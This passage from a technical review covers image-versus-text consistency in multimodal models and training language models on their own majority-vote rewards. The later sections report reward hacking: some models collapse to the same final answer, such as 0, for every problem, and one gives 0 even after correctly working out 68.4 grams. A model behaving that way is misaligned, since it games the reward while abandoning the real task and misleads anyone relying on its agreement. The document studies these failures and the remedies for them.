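| Gemma-3-12B | 77.6 | 69.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

When GPT-5-mini's text answer was wrong, it gave the same answer to all three versions about 45% of the time. Agreement across the versions therefore raised the chance that the text answer was right only from 89% to 94%. When the versions conflicted, the text answer was still right 59% of the time, so it is better to recheck the answer than to discard it.

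Always trusting the text answer when the two conflict would sometimes fail. Most models in REST did better on text, but Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that all five models they tested on questions about research papers did better with page images than with plain text.

### Resolution, colour and font

REST+ is a harder version that shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten different images. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured text. InternVL3-14B was the most consistent model, giving the same answer to the text and all ten images on 72.1% of questions, while GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. A lower score is expected because eleven answers have to match instead of three.

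Resolution had the clearest effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4% at 50, and its consistency across fonts fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. The consistency figures include questions the model misread, and much of the drop must come from misreading. InternVL3-14B read both resolutions equally well, and its consistency fell by less than five points.

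Most models were slightly more accurate with coloured text than with black, and some improved by more than 5% in relative terms with red or yellow. I would not redesign any documents on that basis, because the sample for each colour was small. Each question had only one coloured image, and the colour rotated among six, so each colour was tested on about 180 questions. A 5% relative improvement could be as few as seven extra correct answers.

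The evidence on fonts conflicts. In REST+, van Sprang and colleagues found that changing the font moved most models' accuracy by less than two points, but Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 38 points, with the lowest accuracy in a handwriting font. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because REST+ measures consistency, while they measured accuracy. That can't be the full explanation, since REST+ also compares accuracy between fonts. The choice of handwriting font and the tasks probably matter more. Sun and colleagues included mathematics and programming, while REST+ uses only MMLU.

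### Why reading the words is not enough

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models transcribed text in images almost perfectly but still treated a passage differently when it appeared as an image rather than as text. Highlighting the part of the image that held the answer changed the results much more than restyling the whole image.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to shorter reasoning on images. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters per answer when the questions were text and 32 when they were images, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% on text to 30.7% on images. When the model transcribed each image and then solved the transcript as a separate text question, its accuracy was 94.8%. Training it on its own correct text solutions, paired with images of the questions, raised its accuracy on images to 92.7%. REST prompts models to reason step by step in every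 version, which may be why the stronger models it tested lost only a few points on images of mathematics problems.

A photograph may not contain quite the same information as the words it replaces. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things those words named. All 42 models they tested became less accurate, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words.

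Two people who checked a sample identified 92% and 89% of the pictured things correctly. If such errors were independent, a person would misidentify at least one picture in over a third of the questions, which have between four and five pictures each. Context would often help people identify the pictures, but some conflicts must come from ambiguous pictures.

The internal causes are less clear. Van Sprang and colleagues found that more consistent models had more similar internal representations of matching words and images, but this is only a correlation. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, changed the representations inside three models that handle both sound and images. One set of directions in these representations predicted whether the two answers would conflict, but it may not cause the conflict, because changing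 it hardly affected the answers. Conflicts did arise when the directions that carried the answer were changed for only one of the two inputs.

### The four paths of R-C2

*R-C2*, a training method presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026, uses conflicts between images and text to improve a model. Suppose the model has both a screenshot and the HTML of a shop's web page that lists 265 products.

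1. Take a candidate answer, such as "265".
2. Show the model the HTML and the candidate, and have it write a question with that answer, such as "How many products are in this category?" Do the same with the screenshot to get a second question.
3. Have the model answer each question from the HTML and from the screenshot, without showing it the candidate. This gives four paths: text to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image.
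4. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the candidate and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The questions are all written before training starts, so the reward improves only how the model answers them. The candidate serves as a pseudo-label for a new question.

The alternative in the paper is pooled voting, which extends majority-vote rewards to two kinds of input. The model answers each question four times from the image and four times from the text, and the most common of the eight answers becomes the pseudo-label. If the model gives the same wrong answer all four times from the text and the right answer three times from the image, the wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label and training reinforces it.

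### Whether a cycle escapes the flaw of voting

*R-C2* argues that its cycles avoid this flaw, and the argument has some merit. Suppose the model is asked how many products cost over 100 dollars and wrongly answers "265". A vote could attach that answer to the original question, whereas *R-C2* writes a new question to which "265" may be the right answer.

The rescue works only if the candidate is the right answer to some question about the page. Suppose a chart shows sales of 45 in June, but the model reads the bar as 54. With "54" as the candidate, it writes the question "What were the sales in June?", looks at the chart again and answers 54, so the image-to-image path passes with a wrong answer. The *R-C2* prompt for documents doesn't encourage doubt either, since it presents the candidate as "the correct Answer".

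A separate data table would expose the error, because the model would find 45 there. But many datasets contain only images, so *R-C2* has the model being trained write the text version itself. If it writes "June: 54", all four paths return 54 and receive the full reward. The web pages are safer because their HTML exists independently of the screenshot. Asking the model to compare its description with the picture may not help much, since *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models rely more on what they wrote than on the image.

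### Accuracy and consistency in the results

*R-C2* tested two Qwen models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the averages. Consistency is the share of questions on which the image and text answers matched.

| Training | 3B, text accuracy (%) | 3B, image accuracy (%) | 3B, consistency (%) | 8B, text accuracy (%) | 8B, image accuracy (%) | 8B, consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 84.6 | 72.9 |
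| Pooled voting | 68.8 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 85.3 | 76.0 |
| R-C2 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 85.7 | 76.8 |

*R-C2* raised the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by 4.8 points on text and 2.8 on images, compared with 3.3 and 1.0 for pooled voting. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gains were 2.2 and 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 and 0.7. Much of *R-C2*'s advantage on the smaller model comes from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where it beat pooled voting by 3.6 points on text and 5.3 on images. On documents and infographics, the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points.

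Pooled voting achieved nearly all of the gain in consistency. *R-C2* added only 0.5 points of consistency for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger, so fewer conflicts can't fully explain its better accuracy. A test of the separate paths on ScienceQA supports this. With only the text-to-text and image-to-image paths, accuracy was 74.0% on text and 81.7% on images, already above pooled voting's 73.1% and 78.0%. Adding the two paths that switch between image and text raised accuracy to 76.7% and 83.3%.

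More consistency can also mean more shared errors. After *R-C2* training, the smaller model's image and text answers matched on 84.9% of ScienceQA questions, but only 76.7% of its text answers were right. The model therefore gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at least 8.2% of the questions. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6.0% before training.

The comparison with voting has a more serious weakness, because *R-C2* had information that voting did not. *R-C2* can start from the model's own answers or from correct answers in the training set, without their questions. The paper compares these two starting points on A-OKVQA, which asks questions about photographs, and on the shopping pages. The results for answers from the training set are identical to the main results, so the main comparison must have used those answers.

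| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Photographs: text, image (%) | Photographs: consistency (%) | Web pages: text, image (%) | Web pages: consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3, 86.1 | 67.8 | 69.0, 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Pooled voting | 74.2, 87.7 | 80.2 | 73.3, 64.5 | 70.0 |
| R-C2, own answers | 71.6, 87.3 | 77.6 | 74.9, 65.3 | 68.2 |
| R-C2, training-set answers | 75.2, 88.8 | 80.3 | 74.5, 67.1 | 67.1 |

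(The paper's two tables disagree about which web-page column is text and which is image. The labels here follow the main results.)

*R-C2* did worse than pooled voting on photographs and slightly better on web pages when it started from the model's own answers. This is consistent with the concern about text the model writes itself, because only the web pages have an independent text version. Two benchmarks are too few to be conclusive, but they give little support to the claim that cycles beat voting without outside information.

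### Learning from whichever version works best

In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) also train on conflicts between versions, but use known answers to decide which version to trust. They took written geometry problems and had Gemini 3 Pro draw a diagram for each. Each problem has a version with only text, one with the diagram and as little text as possible, and one with the full text and the diagram.

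For each problem, the model being trained makes 16 attempts from each version, and the version with the most correct answers becomes the teacher. The model then writes a solution from a weaker version, the student. A slowly updated copy of the same model reads that solution alongside the teacher version and gives a probability for each token. If $x_S$ and $x_T$ are the student and teacher versions, the penalty for a solution $y$ is based on

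$$\sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x_S,\ y_{<t})}{\bar{p}(y_t \mid x_T,\ y_{<t})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ comes from the slowly updated copy. The penalty is large when the student favours steps that look unlikely to a model with the better version. A separate reward for correct final answers keeps the model from simply imitating a teacher that may itself be wrong most of the time.

The slow copy was necessary. When Ye and colleagues used the current model as its own teacher instead, training became unstable after about 90 steps and the reward collapsed.

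The main test contains problems that the original model rarely solved from one version but solved more often from the other. The table compares these with an unfiltered sample, using one attempt per problem with Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Selected problems, image (%) | Selected problems, text (%) | Unfiltered, image (%) | Unfiltered, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
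| Ordinary reinforcement learning on both | 18.0 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| MIRROR | 23.6 | 45.7 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

MIRROR beats ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.6 and 6.5 points on the selected problems, but by only 2.5 and 2.1 points on the unfiltered ones, which better reflect ordinary use. MIRROR also raised the share of training problems that the model could solve in both text and image form from 42.5% to 60.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 53.6%.

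Although the model had correct answers to learn from, training mostly improved its reasoning and hardly improved its reading of diagrams. An AI judge sorted the model's errors on a sample of problems with diagrams. Misreading the diagram was the main error on 53.0% of the problems before training and 51.7% after, while faulty reasoning fell from 16.0% to 10.7%.

No published test compares MIRROR directly with *R-C2*, and they suit different situations. MIRROR checks every attempt against a known answer, so it can select a correct answer even when most attempts are wrong. Without known answers, it would need another way to choose the teacher. Choosing the version whose answers agree most often would have the same flaw as voting, because the most common answer can be wrong.

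## Training models to agree with themselves

MIRROR needs known answers to decide which version of a question to trust. Most questions a model could learn from have no recorded answer, so several training methods use the model's own majority vote instead. Using the vote only to select an answer leaves the model unchanged, but using it as a reward makes the model more likely to give the winning answer next time. The model can therefore increase its reward just by agreeing with itself more often.

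Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the samples, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
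4. Adjust the model so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.

The next round samples from the adjusted model, so the pseudo-labels can change as training goes on.

### One update on a wrong majority

Suppose a model answers the coat problem eight times, giving 48 five times and the correct 50 three times. The majority answer, 48, becomes the pseudo-label, so the five wrong samples each get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0. As in CycleCap, training then turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each wrong sample has an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. If the label had been 50, each right sample would have had +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so when there are only two distinct answers, a wrong majority vote exactly reverses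 the update.

The error is also self-reinforcing. If training raises the share of samples with the answer 48 from 62.5% to 70%, the chance that 48 wins the next eight-sample vote rises from 76% to 87%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward eventually drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1.

A wrong vote produces fewer incorrect rewards when the wrong answers are scattered. If the eight answers are 50, 48, 48, 60, 32, 45, 52 and 38, the vote still returns 48, but the five other wrong answers correctly receive a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

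That 92% makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and only two of them match. Six of the eight rewards are then correct, but the update still pushes the model towards the repeated wrong answer. Rewards based on the true answer would all have been 0 and left the model unchanged.

### Gains without answers

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large gains in mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy of a single sample before and after training.

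| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

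Gains on GPQA were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. The model also improved on mathematics tests it had not trained on, so it wasn't just memorising its own votes.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on the easiest problems than on medium ones may well be able to solve the easiest ones but keep generating text after reaching the answer. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens.

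Estimates of how much accuracy is lost by training on votes instead of true answers vary a lot. Zuo and colleagues found that vote training on MATH-500 came close to training on the test's true answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, made the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and found that vote training scored 10 points lower on MATH-500 (80.4% against 90.8%) and 41 points lower on AIME 2024 (22.1% against 62.7%). Training on a test's own answers sets a high bar, but a 41-point gap suggests that votes are a poor substitute for true answers on hard problems.

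### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward and tested it on separate competition problems. When the model trained on MATH or old AIME problems, rewards based on votes worked about as well as rewards based on true answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with votes rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

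The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, since identical answers always match the majority vote. A model that consistently gave the correct answer to each question would get the same reward, but giving one answer to everything is easier to learn.

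In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every problem and earned the full reward. It could still solve some of these problems, but training had taught it to ignore the result. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams before giving 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it wrote the right formula in its working and again answered 0.

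Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in mathematics kept improving under this reward. The others, including a Llama model trained on mathematics, failed if trained for long enough.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement and accuracy together in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, where almost none of its pseudo-labels were right. Its agreement rate approached 100% while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but the example shows that a model can reach near-perfect agreement even when almost none of its answers are correct.

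They also report more serious losses. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, vote training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Across five models and six tests, it raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. They scored each model at the end of a fixed training run. This is fairer than scoring it at its best point, because someone without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

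Small test sets may protect a model from the worst of this. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon gave one fixed answer to each question, and accuracy held up. Once every sample for a question earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can still increase its reward by agreeing with itself more, so training reinforces a shortcut that works on all of them.

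### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The gains from vote training are hard to explain by looking at each question separately. Before vote training, a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on MATH-500. Afterward, its single samples averaged 83.4%, which the model could not have reached just by learning to repeat its old majority answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the difference by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each training step adds up the changes that many questions call for and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question, and nearly all of it came from the others.

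A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but many wrong votes can do more if their errors point the same way. If a hundred people push a car and thirty of them push in random directions, the car still moves forward, but it veers off the road if all thirty push left.

Wilson and colleagues measure the sideways part of the vote's update, $R$, relative to the size of the update that the true answers would give. For a batch of $B$ questions, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority,

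$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_g$ is the typical size of a question's correct contribution, and $s_e$ is the typical size of the error from a wrong vote. The alignment $\rho_g$ measures how far the correct contributions point in the same direction across questions, and $\rho_e$ measures the same for the errors. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated.

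A larger batch cancels unrelated errors but not shared ones. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, the two sizes are equal, and the correct contributions have an alignment of 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.31 with 2,560.

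In five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward. The expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the full update should still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

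Wilson and colleagues ran a controlled test to separate the effect of the number of reward errors from the effect of their pattern. They took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule based on response length. They then compared the resulting updates with the update from the correct rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

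| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Reversed at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Reversed by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Reversed by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |

(Correcting for noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.) When the number of wrong rewards was the same, random errors did not harm the direction, but shared errors nearly ruined it.

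Learning also carried over to questions the model had not trained on. Before vote training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, all of which were excluded from training. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce.

### Where the batch argument stops

The argument depends on a varied batch and errors that differ from question to question. It does not hold when a widespread misconception pushes many questions the same way, or when a model has begun to answer 0 everywhere, because the wrong votes then share a direction. The collapses are therefore easier to reconcile with the theory, since a model can start with scattered errors and gradually acquire a shared one.

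Batch size may matter too. For Qwen3-4B, the shared signal began to dominate unrelated errors at roughly 40 to 50 questions per batch. Shafayat and colleagues used fewer, at 16, but unrelated errors can also cancel over successive training steps.

The training runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted only 20 steps, too short to test the later stages of training. Each step used 256 questions, so the model saw about 5,100 in total. The DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Errors from different steps were already slightly aligned, and they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

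Even over 20 steps, training with true answers worked better than training with votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. Doubling the batch did not close a similar gap earlier in the run, and Wilson and colleagues cannot fully explain it.

One possible cause is the questions on which every sample is wrong. True answers produce no update on these questions, so Wilson and colleagues excluded them when they compared update directions. But the questions remained in training, where a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer on many of them.

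### What each remedy adds

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. The remedies for collapse differ mainly in how much independent evidence they use.

The simplest way to prevent the collapse is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step. This method needs very few known answers, but it can't raise the peak accuracy.

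They also tried two remedies that need no reference answers. One takes all the pseudo-labels from the original model, so that the target can't drift as the model changes. The other trains only on the third of the questions where the model's answers agreed most before training. Both prevented collapse in their tests, but the filter discards the hard questions and still lets through confidently wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also found that labels from the original model, though more stable, gave a much weaker update than fresh ones.

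Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, make fuller use of the votes. Their method has three parts.

- Every answer serves as a possible label, with more weight for those with more votes.
- If even the leading answer has too few votes, the method treats all the samples as wrong and makes them less likely.
- Questions on which the original model agreed less with itself have less influence throughout training.

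In the 5–3 example, if the weights were proportional to the votes, 48 would get a weight of 5/8 and 50 would get 3/8 instead of none. Because the two updates are exact opposites, the net push towards 48 would shrink to a quarter of its original size, but it would still be in the wrong direction.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on six mathematics and science tests after training on DAPO.

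| Training | Information used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.0 |
| Majority-vote reward | Current votes | 42.2 |
| Easiest questions only | Current votes, filtered by earlier agreement | 42.8 |
| Labels from the original model | Earlier votes | 43.1 |
| RESTRAIN | All answers and their vote counts | 51.0 |
| True answers | Answer key | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN nearly matches training on true answers, but only because it did better on the two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, which are closer to the training data, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training on true answers. With another model, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% over all six tests, below the 39.6% for true answers but clearly above the 30.6% for the plain vote.

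*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) takes a similar approach. It rewards an answer only when agreement meets a strict standard, and it labels some other answers as wrong. Distrusting small majorities makes sense because they are wrong more often, but none of these methods can detect a large majority that is wrong.

*From the Inside Out* does the reverse and reduces the influence of questions whose samples are nearly all the same, because training may have produced the agreement. Combined with a confidence-weighted vote, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024, far below the 62.7% it reached with true answers. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because low agreement is a bad sign at any stage, while high agreement becomes less trustworthy as training proceeds.

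Asking each question in a second wording adds a little more evidence, because some errors depend on the wording. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training with this check kept the vote's accuracy stable on three Qwen models, while accuracy fell sharply under ordinary vote training. In the wider comparison by Wang and colleagues, however, Co-Reward, which also looks for agreement across versions of a question, beat ordinary vote training in only 2 of 30 combinations.

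Their own method makes smaller changes when a vote looks unstable, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 cases. But on AIME 2025 it collapsed with the same two models as the plain vote. It reduces the damage from unlucky samples but cannot detect when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, March 2026) adds evidence from outside the votes. Another language model turns each solution into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. In the 5–3 example, suppose each solution that passes counts as two votes. If only the three correct solutions pass, 50 wins by six votes to five, and the update now favours the right answer. If two of the wrong solutions also pass, 48 wins by seven to six.

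| Model | AIME 2024, plain vote (%) | AIME 2024, with tools (%) | MATH-500, plain vote (%) | MATH-500, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

All five models that Liao and colleagues tested improved on every benchmark, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points over the plain vote. Five points on AIME are only one and a half questions, and the MATH-500 gains are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The consistency of the gains is therefore more convincing than any single gain. The program also comes from the solution it checks, so it should catch arithmetic slips but not a misread question.

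Another option is to prepare the model before vote training. Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions whose final answers were known to be correct. Vote training then improved this model, though it had failed on the ordinary version. The preparation supplies a great deal of outside information, but only before the voting starts. The worked solutions were essential, because training on the same problems with only their final answers did not help.

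### Why agreement loses its meaning

Before a model is trained to agree with itself, agreement can help identify right answers. The model tends to agree with itself more on questions it can solve, so right answers pass an agreement check more often than wrong ones. Training with a majority-vote reward raises agreement both on questions the model can solve and on those it can't. Both pass rates move towards 100%, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and passing the check becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

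Agreement can become a less reliable check even when training makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and an answer passes the check if at least 80% of the samples agree on it. If 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones pass, that makes 48 right and 12 wrong, so a passing answer is right 80% of the time. After vote training, the model gets 70 right, but its samples agree on every question. All 100 answers now pass the same threshold, and a passing answer is right only 70% of the time.

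The gap between agreement and accuracy widens during vote training. Yang and colleagues found that the agreement rate rose much faster with a vote reward than with a reward based on true answers, and that accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. In the runs by Wilson and colleagues, the share of samples that matched the vote started 9 points above the share that were correct. After 20 steps, the gap was 15 points with vote training but stayed at 9 or 10 with true answers.

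Round-trip rewards carry the same risk, as CycleGAN's hidden signals showed. A threshold chosen before such training needs to be measured again afterwards, on questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
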